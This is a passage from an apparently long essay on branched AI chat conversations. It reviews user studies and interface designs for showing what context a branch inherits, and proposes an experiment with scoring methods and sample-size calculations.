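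The less successful half of the online players believed more strongly than the more successful half that WordBot remembered past games (an average rating of 4.4 against 3.6) and that it adjusted its hints to their guesses (4.6 against 3.9). Both beliefs resemble a false inclusion, because the player thinks the AI is using information that it isn't. The second belief could make someone lose a game, because a player who thinks the next hint is a reaction to their last guess will look for a connection that isn't there.

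The study can't show that these beliefs caused the losses, since players may have formed them because they kept losing. The losers also gave higher average ratings to all seven survey statements, so some may have been more inclined to agree. People who played ten rounds answered the survey no differently from those who played five, and familiarity with machine learning or coding did not predict who won.

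Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tried to change people's mental models by teaching them. For five days, 62 people used an internet radio service that chose songs for them and let them correct its choices. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the service chose songs. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on a comprehension test, both straight afterward and five days later.

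The benefits of understanding the service were less clear. People's understanding at the end did not predict their satisfaction with its playlists or whether they thought adjusting it had been worth the effort. Improvement in their understanding over the five days did predict whether they found the effort worthwhile, but accounted for only about 7% of the differences between people. The study measured opinions rather than correct decisions, because nobody can say objectively which song a person should hear.

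People who had only the basic lesson grew more confident that they understood how the service worked, from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, but their test scores did not improve significantly. Someone who has used branches for a week may likewise feel they know what carries over without having learned it.

These experiments make it plausible that a user who understands what a branch contains will make better decisions about its answers. The evidence is strongest when people make the same kind of decision many times and quickly see the result, but most people don't use a branched chat that way.

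### What studies of language models add

Research on current assistants supports the first step, from belief to trust. In the database study, participants trusted the model more when they thought it had suitable context. One participant, P09, had more faith in the assistants at work because they had context on the company's data. Seymour and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about how Copilot produced answers affected what they typed. Neither result shows that the beliefs were wrong or led to worse decisions.

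Degachi and colleagues had 16 participants use four versions of a search assistant built on GPT-4 for tasks such as replacing an ingredient in a recipe and identifying a mushroom. Most could describe roughly how such systems work, but few could use that description to explain a particular answer. Eleven were unclear about how the model, its data and their own question combined to produce a reply. The same person might say that the assistant predicts the next word and, a little later, that it looks up answers in a database.

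P23, the AI researcher in the CanvasConvo study, had a similar gap between general and specific knowledge. Most of the 16 search participants knew about conversation history only implicitly. They asked incomplete follow-up questions that relied on it, or started a new chat when the assistant got stuck, but seldom named it as part of the system.

Each of the four versions of the assistant revealed more about how it worked than the one before. The first showed only the answer, the second added sources, the third added the search query that the assistant had constructed from the user's question and the conversation so far, and the fourth added whether the sources supported the answer. The researchers included the query to show the role of conversation history. Participants noticed it and liked being able to paste it into a search engine, but did not use it to understand how the history affected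 the answer. Average satisfaction was lower with each of the other three versions than with the first. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so this may be partly because participants grew tired or more critical.

The researchers concluded that poor mental models may prevent people from trusting conversational search appropriately. Participants' trust was unstable, and distrust was stronger than trust. But the researchers did not compare each person's trust with whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show how much of the distrust was misplaced. Some of it may have been sensible, especially distrust of answers about mushrooms.

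### Whether users check answers anyway

Wrong beliefs about context may do little damage if people check what an assistant tells them regardless of what they think it knows. Degachi and colleagues' study offers some support for this. Participants searched the web, asked questions again, compared assistants and challenged answers, and only one of the 16 mentioned becoming less careful by the end of the session. But they were mostly young, highly educated people with above-average technical knowledge, and they knew a researcher was watching.

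Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 368,644 cases from chat logs in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, using an AI model to sort the replies. Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of cases, either by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it, and carried on without any visible check in the rest.

The true rate of checking could be higher, because the logs don't record whether someone looked elsewhere before continuing. Biswas and Lin could also only study answers that received a reply, so they excluded the last answer in each conversation. That answer matters most for reliance because it is often the one a user acts on.

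Checking also varied widely between conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical problems were more than twice as likely to fall into that group as conversations about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular user will check a particular branch.

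Even a careful user may choose a check that can't find the problem. Searching the web can confirm that the walk exists, that it is 12 kilometers long and that the views are good, but not that the assistant's context included the knee. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't add that information, so the model may just confirm that it is a lovely walk. Comparing the route with the user's own needs would reveal the problem, but users have less reason to do this if they think the assistant already has.

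People sometimes accept a bad answer even after asking further questions about it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a quiz, a summarizing task and a trip to plan. Participants had a search engine and an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. Some people who relied too much on the assistant hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but still accepted the error. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they copied. The researchers had told participants to use the assistant and warned that their pay might be reduced if they didn't take the task seriously, which may have encouraged some to accept its answers.

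The planted errors were false statements, which a search could expose. An answer that leaves out a user's constraint may contain no false statement, so it could be harder to catch, but the study did not test this.

Correcting a belief may not change behavior either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in an assistant's answers about research papers to evidence. People reported trusting the assistant less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. One possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that people became warier of the model but trusted the system as a whole more because it showed them the evidence. A user who learns that a branch lacks some of their information could likewise trust it less and still follow its advice.

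## Ways to show users what a branch knows

To get a suitable recipe, the cook needs to know that the dessert branch's context includes the nut allergy but not the change to eight guests. Designers have built or proposed at least seven ways to show users what a branch's context includes, from a line across the chat to an assistant that points out what it is missing. They include the markers of shared history and the branch summaries that *Conversations in Space* recommends. Hardly anyone has tested whether these designs reduce users' mistakes about the context.

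A display can show what a branch has more easily than what it lacks. A complete list of the dessert branch's context would include the allergy, but the cook would have to notice that the new guest count is missing. Most displays are therefore better at preventing false exclusions than false inclusions. The table assumes that each display is accurate and that the branch receives nothing through account memory.

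| Design | Does it show that the allergy carried over? | Does it show that the eight guests did not? | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at the branch point | Yes, if the user scrolls up | Only by omission | Almost none |
| Map with the active path highlighted | Yes | Yes, because message 5 is off the path | Learning to read the map |
| List of what is in the context | Yes | Only by omission | Reading the list |
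| Choice of inheritance rule | If the user works it out from the rule | If the user works it out from the rule | A decision for each branch |
| Switches to include or exclude messages | Yes | Yes, if the switches cover other branches | A decision for each message |
| Summary on entry | If the summary mentions it | If the summary covers other branches | Reading a few lines |
| Assistant that says what it lacks | No | If the product tells the model about the other branch | Answering its questions |

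### Marking the shared history

ChatGPT draws a horizontal line where the copied messages end. Users don't have to learn anything to use it, and they can scroll up to check that the allergy is there. But the line is ambiguous. One user might think the assistant has everything above it, and another might think the old chat ends there and a new one begins. The line also scrolls out of sight as the branch grows. According to BGR, ChatGPT lists a branch as a separate chat rather than nesting it under the original, so in the sidebar only the title suggests that the two are related. The chat app LibreChat gives the new chat the same title as the original.

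A designer could add a sentence to the line, such as "The assistant has the messages above, but nothing later in the original chat." The cook could tell from this that the assistant doesn't have the new guest count. But the product would have to change the sentence when it isn't accurate. The second half may be false if account memory is on. The first half may be false after compaction, unless the product grays out the messages it no longer sends in full.

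### Maps of the active path

A map draws the whole conversation as a tree and highlights the messages that lead to the current branch. It can show what the branch is missing better than a line can, because the cook can see that message 5 is off the highlighted path. The cook still has to know that "off the path" means "not sent", which participant P23 in the CanvasConvo study did not know.

Maps also take effort to use alongside a chat. Another CanvasConvo participant, P20, found it confusing to switch between the canvas and the chat, although both showed the same conversation. F7, one of the expert users interviewed before the prototype existed, already had files laid out in a code editor and did not want to coordinate that layout with a second one.

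*Mixed-Initiative Context* is the most detailed study of a map that controls the context. It describes a prototype called Contextify, which looks like ChatGPT with an extra collapsible panel, the Context Map, that shows each message as a box. By default, a branch inherits the main conversation up to the branch point and nothing from parallel branches. The user can exclude a message, which removes it from the context without deleting it, or include one from elsewhere on the map.

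For each reply, Contextify takes the messages on the current path, removes the excluded ones, adds the included ones and sorts the result by time. In the dinner plan, the cook could include message 5, the change to eight guests, in the dessert branch. The model would then receive it between the new menu and the dessert question.

### What Contextify's users said

Six people tried Contextify in remote sessions of about an hour. They were graduate students and people working in industry, and all regularly used ChatGPT or similar assistants. Each did one 15-minute design task in ChatGPT and another in Contextify, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and the tasks. One task was to design a device that helps people stay focused without missing critical information, and the other was to design a device for managing important everyday objects. Participants had about three minutes to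 learn Contextify's controls, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

Before using Contextify, P3 had not known that chat assistants could branch. P1 and P4 had tried branching elsewhere and disliked it. P1 found it too coarse, and P4 found the context neither visible nor controllable. P4 felt this had changed with Contextify: "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not." P5 spoke of knowing which branches a piece of work might involve.

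The researchers conclude that participants felt in control mainly because they could see the context, more than because they could change it. Elsewhere they make a weaker claim, that participants valued knowing what was in the context "as much as being able to change it." The study can't show which claim is right, because Contextify provided the map and the controls together. P4, who described the benefit most clearly, mentioned both. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give some users a map they could see but not edit.

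P2 explained it differently, saying that control also comes from simplicity. P2 preferred to work with whole projects and saw managing individual messages as "more of a backend function." Showing more detail about the context could have left P2 with less control.

Contextify scored 72.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a little above the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers asked the questions aloud, which may have encouraged kind answers, and with only six participants, the average could easily have been several points higher or lower. Participants thought a new user would need between 20 minutes and two hours to learn the system, mostly because of the map. They had used it for 15 minutes, so by their own estimates they were still learning it when they judged it. Their inexperience could have made the map seem harder than it is, or hidden problems that only appear once someone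 depends on it.

### What the map left out

Contextify's map left out some of what the model received. The prototype summarized each path in the background and placed the summaries in the system prompt, the instructions a product sends along with the conversation. When a user finished a branch, the model in the main conversation received a summary of it, which the prompt limited to 30 words. In a branch, the model could receive two or three sentences about progress in the main conversation. The researchers deliberately kept this out of the interface, partly so users would discover for themselves what they needed.

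A user could therefore read the map correctly and still make a false exclusion, believing the model lacked information it had. P3 opened branches for temporary side questions so that they would not "contaminate the whole conversation," but a summary could have carried a branch's conclusion into the main conversation. In the dinner plan, the map would show message 5 outside the dessert branch, while the summary of the main conversation might well describe a dinner for eight. Excluding a message might not solve the problem either, because a summary written earlier could still contain its gist.

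P4 reported being able to tell what was in the context window. This was probably true of the messages but may not have been true of the information in them, and nobody checked. The researchers logged which messages were active, so they could have asked P4 whether the model had a particular fact and compared the answer with the log and the system prompt. The hidden summaries were short, and a 15-minute task may have produced few of them, so they may have made little difference. Even so, the study's best evidence for showing users the context is that P4 felt they knew what was in it, although they couldn't see all of it.

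### Lists and switches

A list can be more complete than a map because it can include things outside the tree, such as files, custom instructions and memories. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) described an early example, a prototype that turned each piece of a conversation into an object the user could hide, edit, delete or drag to reorder. Hidden objects turned gray. The user could also ask the model to condense several objects into one summary, then click on the summary to see the originals. Objects could also be dragged into another conversation.

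Huang and colleagues wanted what the user saw to match what the model would receive. They built the prototype on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a time when long chats often outgrew the context window and users kept assuming the model still had the older messages. They did not run a user study, so nobody knows whether the prototype corrected that assumption. The principle is still sound, because if the product builds the context from the same list it shows the user, the two can't differ.

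ChatGPT's source list, by contrast, appears after an answer and covers only material that personalized it. In January 2026, ChatGPT began listing any past chat it used to answer a question, Tom's Guide reported. Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release note, dates the wider feature's release on all consumer plans to May 5. Users can open a source, mark it as irrelevant, or delete the chat it came from. According to OpenAI, the sources don't appear in conversations shared by link, so a recipient can't see that the sender's memories shaped the answers.

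The news site VentureBeat described these sources as context that the model itself reports, separate from businesses' own logs of what their systems retrieved, and warned that the two could conflict. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security company HiddenLayer, told the site that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own." If the cook sees a past chat about the dinner among the sources, that is good evidence that ChatGPT used it, but the eight guests may still have influenced the recipe even if no such chat is listed.

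A complete list of what is in a two-hundred-message branch would have at least two hundred entries, and few people would read it before asking the AI for a dessert. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about whether companies should disclose their system prompts, lists as one argument against disclosure that too much information would make a system harder to use. A search box might work better than a long list. The cook could type "guests" and see that the only number in the context is six.

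Switches let users correct the context as well as inspect it. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025), from a workshop at a conference for research software engineers, criticized chat interfaces for not letting users hide irrelevant exchanges or reorder messages. Some products now offer part of this. In *Fork with only displayed messages*, a user of the chat app TypingMind mentions its "exclude from context" option and asks for a fork that copies only the displayed messages, because some questions have a dozen alternative replies.

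Excluding one message may not remove its information from the context. Suppose you complain to an assistant about a colleague's report, then exclude the complaint before asking for a fresh opinion. If the assistant's reply began "I can see why the missing figures annoyed you", that reply still reveals the complaint. Contextify treats a message and its reply as separate boxes, so a user could easily exclude one and leave the other. A better switch would offer to exclude later messages that repeat the information, though the product would need a model to find them, and the model might miss some.

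Users also have to remember what they have switched off. Suppose a cook excludes the conversation about seating to keep the context short, forgetting that it mentions a guest in a wheelchair. The cook then believes the branch knows about the guest when it does not, which is a false inclusion. Graying out an excluded message helps only while it is on the screen.

### Choosing what a branch receives

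Some products let users choose what a branch inherits when they create it. LibreChat has a menu with three options for what to copy, including the visible path alone and that path with its related branches, and a checkbox for leaving out files. Hemanth and Saha's prototype also prompts users to choose, and aliexe has proposed that ChatGPT do the same.

Asking helps because users learn the options while they are thinking about the new branch. Someone who has just clicked "selected message only" is unlikely to believe that the whole chat was carried over. But users have to choose before they know what information they will need in the branch. A cook who starts an empty branch to ask about chocolate may be working on a full recipe ten minutes later, in a branch that doesn't include the allergy. People also stop reading menus they see often. LibreChat has an option to remember the user's choice,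 which saves time, but they may later forget which rule is in force.

The options must describe what the model will receive as well as what will be copied. LibreChat's "related branches" are alternative versions of messages that are copied into the new chat. If the app sends the model only the current path, as software that stores a tree normally does, those versions would be available to the user but not to the model. A user who chose that option to give the assistant more information would then wrongly believe it had those versions, a false inclusion caused by the menu's wording.

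ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid one of these problems. Before starting one, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories and custom instructions, and can't change this afterward. This is inconvenient, but a user who chose an unpersonalized chat doesn't have to wonder later whether the setting still applies. A branch could have a similar fixed option for second opinions.

When the user deletes a temporary branch, Hemanth and Saha's prototype also asks whether to merge the branch's contents into the parent or discard them. This makes it clear that the parent doesn't have those contents yet. Hemanth and Saha have not tested this with users.

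### Summaries and warnings

A short summary at the top of a branch could help most when someone returns after a few days and can't remember where the branch began. If the branch starts from the summary alone, the product can show the user the same text that the model receives. If the branch receives the full history, the user may wrongly conclude that the model didn't receive whatever the summary omits.

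The instructions for writing the summary also matter. Contextify told its summarizing model to give the reason for a branch and its main conclusion, and to leave out intermediate steps and failed attempts. This is a sensible way to spare the model a long transcript. But in a cook's conversation, the walnut salad that the assistant dropped because of the allergy counts as a failed attempt, so the summary might not mention nuts at all.

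A summary could also cover what the branch has missed. The product stores both branches, so it could show the cook a notice such as "In the original chat you changed the number of guests to eight. This branch doesn't have that." This would deal with false inclusion more directly than any other design here, but it would be hard to do well, because a model would have to pick out the one change that matters from everything said elsewhere. If it reported every change, users would soon ignore the notices, and if it left out an important change, they might assume nothing had changed.

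The assistant could give the warning itself, but only with the product's help, since nothing in the dessert branch's context shows that the guest count has changed. The product could insert a note saying that the user continued the original chat after the branch point, and the assistant could then ask whether anything had changed before planning quantities. Placeholders for missing text helped models considerably in *AbsenceBench*, which is a reason to expect such a note to work, though that test used documents, not conversations. Asking before every reply would be tiresome, so the assistant would also need to judge when the answer mattered.

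Without such a note, users shouldn't rely on an assistant's account of what information it has. In *MemUse* (2026), a test of how models use long conversations, GPT-4.1-mini received all the earlier messages and replied to 72 new ones that called for information from them. It invented a memory in 17 replies and admitted to not remembering in only two. GPT-4.1-mini is small and well behind today's models, but its failures are a reason to have the product provide the information, since it has a record of what it sent the model.

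### Sent is not the same as used

Even when complete, the displays described so far show only what the product sent to the model, and the model may receive a fact without using it. In *MemUse*, GPT-4.1-mini had the full conversation in its context and answered 79% of direct questions about the facts correctly. When it had to bring them up unprompted in an ordinary reply, it did so correctly in only six of the 72 cases. Another 19 replies gave only the gist, and 28 were generic and didn't use the earlier conversation.

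A list of the context would have been accurate in all 72 cases, and a user who read it would have had good reason to expect a better answer. The list could even do harm, because someone planning a walk who sees "bad knee" on it may stop checking the route for steep descents.

*Mixed-Initiative Context* acknowledges this limit and suggests interaction logs as one possible way around it, but leaves the problem open. Designers can at least use wording that the product can check, such as "sent to the assistant", rather than "the assistant knows" or "taken into account", which imply something about the answer.

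It may help if the assistant states the constraints it applied, such as "no nuts, serves six", because the cook can compare them with the plan and spot the wrong number of guests. The model generates this line too, so it could still list "no nuts" above a recipe containing almonds. But the cook will see the assumption about the guests without opening a separate panel.

### Whether displays improve judgment

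People can feel that they understand a system better without checking its answers any more carefully. *Memolet* (Yen and Zhao, 2024) tested an interface for reusing past conversations, which it divided into small objects called Memolets. Users could search these, arrange them on a canvas and refer to them in a prompt. Twelve people worked on two writing, programming or travel tasks with an ordinary chat assistant. A day later, they did follow-up tasks that required the earlier conversations, one with Memolet and one with the ordinary assistant plus a search function.

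Participants gave Memolet a median of 5 out of 5 for understanding how the AI reused their past conversations, against 2 for the ordinary assistant. The ratings for control over the answers were the same. Five people said they trusted Memolet's answers more. But eight tended to stop clicking the references that let them check an answer against the original conversation. One of them skipped this check because the system always seemed to understand what they wanted.

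Yen and Zhao point out that these people may have remembered what the Memolets contained, in which case skipping the check was reasonable. The study did not record whether they missed any errors. Still, their behavior is a plausible example of how a context display could go wrong. People who choose the material themselves can easily assume that the answer is faithful to it, and Yen and Zhao worry about answers that cite a Memolet but misstate what it says.

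An incomplete context list might reassure people simply by being there. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, cite work in which explanations had a similar effect, raising people's trust in an AI even when the explanations did not reflect how it had reached its answer. They also cite findings that people shown a model's reasoning trusted it mainly when they agreed with the conclusion, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Displays don't always raise trust, though. In the *PaperTrail* study, evidence beside the answers lowered trust but did not significantly change reliance.

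Karny and colleagues then found that a display can improve judgment. Their interface used activity inside a language model to score it on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). A circular chart beside the chat showed the scores. The 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, talked to it, and then rated how it had behaved. Some saw no chart, others a fixed chart, and others a chart that updated after each message.

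People with either chart made better judgments than people with neither, by about a third of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a chart did better than about 64% of the people without one. The updating chart worked better than the fixed one. Both charts also reduced overconfidence, whereas a display that only reassured people would increase it.

The comparison with branches is loose because the charts showed a chatbot's character, not which facts it had. But two of the methods would also work for branches. Before the study, the researchers checked the display's scores and found that these closely tracked the trait levels they had asked a model to express. They also tested people's judgments instead of relying on how transparent the interface felt. The better results from the updating chart suggest that a context display should also update during the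 conversation, for instance when compaction removes a message, instead of appearing only when the branch opens.

### The case for leaving it to the assistant

Some people don't want to manage context themselves. The Contextify study classed three of its six participants as preferring to delegate. P3 thought the AI was "more organized than me," and P5 expected it to sort the material first and show only a high-level version for review. P6 preferred to set the goals at the start and step in when reviewing the results. For short tasks, P3 would rather open a new chat than arrange an old one.

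OpenAI makes a similar case for ChatGPT's memory, saying it lets new conversations start from shared context that users don't have to supply again. If an assistant always selected the right facts, a cook could be wrong about what a branch inherits and still get a nut-free dessert for eight. Displaying what the branch knows would then take up the cook's attention without improving anything. This selection has been getting better, and users who delegate it may be making a sensible bet.

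Users can delegate part of the work of branching to an AI. Contextify's AI suggested when to open a branch or return from one, and the user decided whether to accept. Its instructions were to do nothing when in doubt, because a missed suggestion was often better than an annoying one. P4 admitted to often forgetting to branch without such prompts, but did not want new branches suggested once the direction was set. P2 worried that an overly active AI would influence their judgment, and P1 worried that users would end up clicking "accept" with an "empty head."

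An assistant also can't always tell from the conversation why the user opened a branch, so even one that is good at finding relevant context can include material the user needs left out. It can work out that an allergy is relevant to a dessert. But a complaint about a colleague's report is also relevant to an opinion of that report, and a user who wants a fresh opinion needs the assistant to leave the complaint out. Relevant context should also be left out for the tenant who asks a second time whether the lease allows subletting, and for someone who doesn't want a diagnosis in a letter to their employer.

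P5 suggested giving people a vague, high-level view of the same structure that the AI sees precisely. A product built this way could choose most of the context itself and, when a branch opens, ask only whether to continue from that point or start without the user's earlier opinions and the assistant's earlier answers. That is the choice the assistant is least able to make for the user. Users who wanted the details could open the full list of context.

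## Testing whether users understand a branch

Nobody has yet asked users what information the model has in a branch and compared their answers with what it received. *Conversations in Space*, with 24 participants, and *Mixed-Initiative Context*, with six, relied on ratings, interviews and usage logs. An experiment could test users' understanding by building a conversation with known contents, asking people what information the model has in one branch, observing what they do with the model's answer, and comparing interfaces.

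### Building a conversation with known contents

With small changes, the dinner plan can serve as a test. Before the branch point, the user mentions that the kitchen has no oven and that one guest is allergic to nuts. After it, the user raises the number of guests from six to eight in the original branch, and adds in a separate branch about drinks that one guest avoids alcohol. The participant then opens a dessert branch, which has the first two facts but not the new guest count or the alcohol restriction. Any of the four facts could make a dessert unsuitable.

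Participants send these messages themselves from a script, so everyone has the same conversation. At the end of the study, they list the facts they remember, which helps distinguish forgetting from false inclusion. Someone who has simply forgotten that eight people are coming won't mention it in the dessert branch either.

The researchers confirm what each branch receives by reading the requests their software sends, or by planting codewords if they can't see the requests. They keep account memory off so that only the inheritance rule determines what a branch receives.

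### Asking what the branch knows

The participant writes a request for a dessert and presses "send". Before showing the reply, the software asks how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the assistant already had each of the four facts in this branch. With this timing, the questions can't influence the request, and the reply can't give the answers away by beginning "since you have no oven".

*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used a similar prediction task. Participants saw eight examples, predicted whether an AI would classify each as forged or authentic, rated how sure they were and wrote their reasons. Asking for reasons would be especially useful when testing whether users understand branches, because users can guess the right answer. If 40% of users know the inheritance rule and the other 60% guess at random, about 70% will answer a yes-or-no question correctly. A reason such as "It copies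 everything above this point" is better evidence of understanding than a correct "yes".

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) compares about ten other ways to find out what people believe about a system, and the table shows five of them applied to branches.

| Method | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Estimates whether the branch has each fact | Depends on which facts the researchers choose |
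| Thinking aloud | Talks through the task while doing it | Takes long to analyze and may change behavior |
| Drawing | Sketches what passes from one branch to another | Takes time |
| Critique | Says what is right and wrong in a given explanation of branching | May reveal only part of what the person believes |
| Interview afterward | Explains how branches work | Depends on the interviewer, and people overestimate their understanding |

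*Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends using more than one method to test understanding, because the results can disagree. It cites a study in which people who made better drawings of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. It also suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for the slower methods. The researchers could therefore ask a small group to draw how branches work, then give everyone else the prediction questions. The drawings might show whether people imagine a copy, a live link or a fresh start.

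### Scoring the answers

A participant who answers above 50% counts as believing the branch has the fact, and one who answers below 50% counts as believing it doesn't. An answer of exactly 50% counts as unsure, and therefore not correct. Accuracy is the share of facts the participant gets right. The false inclusion rate is the share of missing facts that the participant thinks the branch has, and the false exclusion rate is the share of included facts that the participant thinks it lacks.

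Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish someone who thinks the dessert branch has everything from someone who thinks it starts empty, because both get two of the four facts right. But the false inclusion rate is 100% for the first person and 0% for the second, and a designer would need to tell them different things.

These measures also ignore how sure people are. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth:

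Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of facts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the branch has the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The table shows the calculation for two imaginary participants.

| Fact | Does the branch have it? | Confident participant | Squared error | Hesitant participant | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
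| No oven | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Nut allergy | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Eight guests | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| No alcohol | No | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.37 | | 0.19 |

Both participants are right about the allergy and the alcohol and wrong about the oven and the guests. Their accuracy is 50%, and so are their false inclusion and false exclusion rates. But the confident participant's Brier score is twice the other's, and worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Interviews tend to miss users like the confident participant.

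A better Brier score doesn't always mean better understanding. If a display made the confident participant so unsure that they answered 50% to everything, their score would improve from 0.37 to 0.25, though they would have learned nothing about which facts carried over. The researchers should therefore report accuracy as well. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices using a chatbot to solve machine learning problems, similarly scored a quiz both by the number of correct beliefs and by accuracy weighted by confidence.

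The researchers could also ask participants to estimate how many facts they judged correctly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured how much people overrated themselves by subtracting their actual number of correct answers from their estimate.

### Observing reliance

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a good reason to continue testing after the prediction questions, even though stopping there would be less work. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content of a plate of food to be above a given level. In another, 102 people made the judgment themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations were either photos of similar plates or lists of ingredients.

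People predicted the AI's answers equally well whether it explained them with photos or ingredient lists (64% correct), and they trusted it more with the photos. When they had to make the decision themselves, they trusted it more with the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer more often with the photos (63% of the time, against 48% with the lists). A designer couldn't have learned from the prediction scores or the trust ratings which explanation helped people catch mistakes. The same could happen with branches, since a user may know that the guest count didn't carry over and still not think of it when choosing a recipe.

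The researchers therefore need to observe what participants do. They can check whether each request restates the guest count, and log whether the participant scrolled up, asked a follow-up question or opened a context display. They can also check whether the shopping list the participant hands in at the end would feed eight people.

The shopping list matters because people rarely accept or reject a chat answer as a whole. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may take one part of a reply and discard another, and that an assistant's influence builds up over many turns. It suggests measuring results as well as agreement, tracking whether people verify answers, and planting errors in controlled studies.

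To control the errors, the researchers write the replies in advance. If the participant doesn't mention the new guest count, the reply is a chocolate mousse for six, which needs no oven and contains no nuts or alcohol, so its only error is the number of guests. If the participant does mention it, the mousse serves eight.

Everyone then does a trip task, in which they plan the food for a weekend away. This time the number of travelers rises from four to five before the branch point, so the branch has the right number and the reply is correct. With both tasks, the researchers can calculate two rates:

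- Over-reliance is the number of wrong answers that people accept, divided by the number of wrong answers they receive.
- Under-reliance is the number of right answers that people reject, divided by the number of right answers they receive.

The over-reliance rate can mislead when participants can prevent the error by restating a fact. Suppose 20 of 100 people restate the guest count without a display, and 48 of the other 80 accept the mousse for six. With a display, 50 restate it, and 35 of the other 50 accept the mousse. The over-reliance rate rises from 60% to 70% because the people who still get the wrong answer are less careful. But the display helped, since 35 people end up with too little dessert instead of 48. The researchers should also report the share of all participants who hand in a wrong list.

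*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten used rates like these. Another ten used a newer pair of measures, which require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the AI gives it. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

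The newer measures separate people who follow the AI from people who already agreed with it, but they would interfere with the dinner task. The task tests whether people overlook the eight guests, and a participant who has to write down the number of portions before seeing the recipe will probably remember them. The simpler rates are a better choice for the main experiment.

### Comparing interfaces

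The researchers randomly assign each participant to an interface with or without a context display. The display could be a list of the messages the branch has received, or a sentence at the branch point explaining what has carried over. Both interfaces use the same branches, inheritance rule and prepared replies.

Giving every participant both interfaces would take fewer people, but using one would affect how they used the other. Degachi and colleagues showed participants their four search assistants in the same order because they feared that disappearing features would confuse people, so they could not rule out effects of practice or fatigue.

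The researchers also need to know whether participants looked at the display. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, participants had to press a button to reveal each explanation, which left a record of who opened it. If a display makes no difference and only a tenth of the participants opened it, the designer should make it more visible before rewriting it.

Real displays are sometimes incomplete, as Contextify's map was, so the experiment should test incomplete displays too. In the trip task, half of the people with a display see a complete one. The other half see one that omits the message about the fifth traveler, although the model received it. Someone who relies on the incomplete display will believe that the branch has the old number of travelers, which is a false exclusion, and may reject a correct plan. If people with the incomplete display reject the plan more often than people with no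 display, the incomplete display is doing harm.

A display can also list a message that compaction has removed, which would encourage false inclusion. Testing for this needs a separate task in which the list suggests a wrong answer. The researchers could run both tests with and without a warning that the list may be incomplete, to see whether the warning is enough.

### How many people the experiment needs

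The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as whether each participant is right about the guest count in the dessert branch. Suppose they want to detect a difference between 70% correct without the display and 85% with it. These percentages are planning assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give an approximate formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, where *p̄* is their average:

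*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.70, *p*₂ = 0.85 and *p̄* = 0.775, the formula gives

*n* = (1.1575 + 0.4892)² ÷ 0.0225 = 120.5,

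so each group needs 121 people. By the same formula, a study with 24 people in two groups of 12 would have only about a 14% chance of detecting this difference.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more people. An improvement from 70% to 77.5% would take about 540 people per group to detect. If only 10% of users were wrong and a display halved that share, each group would need about 433 people. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates the same figure for these percentages in a surgical example.

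The calculation assumes one yes-or-no outcome per person. If 30 people each answer four questions, the 120 answers aren't independent, because someone who thinks the branch starts empty will get several questions wrong for the same reason.

It takes a different calculation to find out how common a mistake is. Hickey and colleagues show that about 400 people are enough to estimate any percentage to within 5 points. With 121 people, the margin could be as wide as 9 points.

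### When the questions change the behavior

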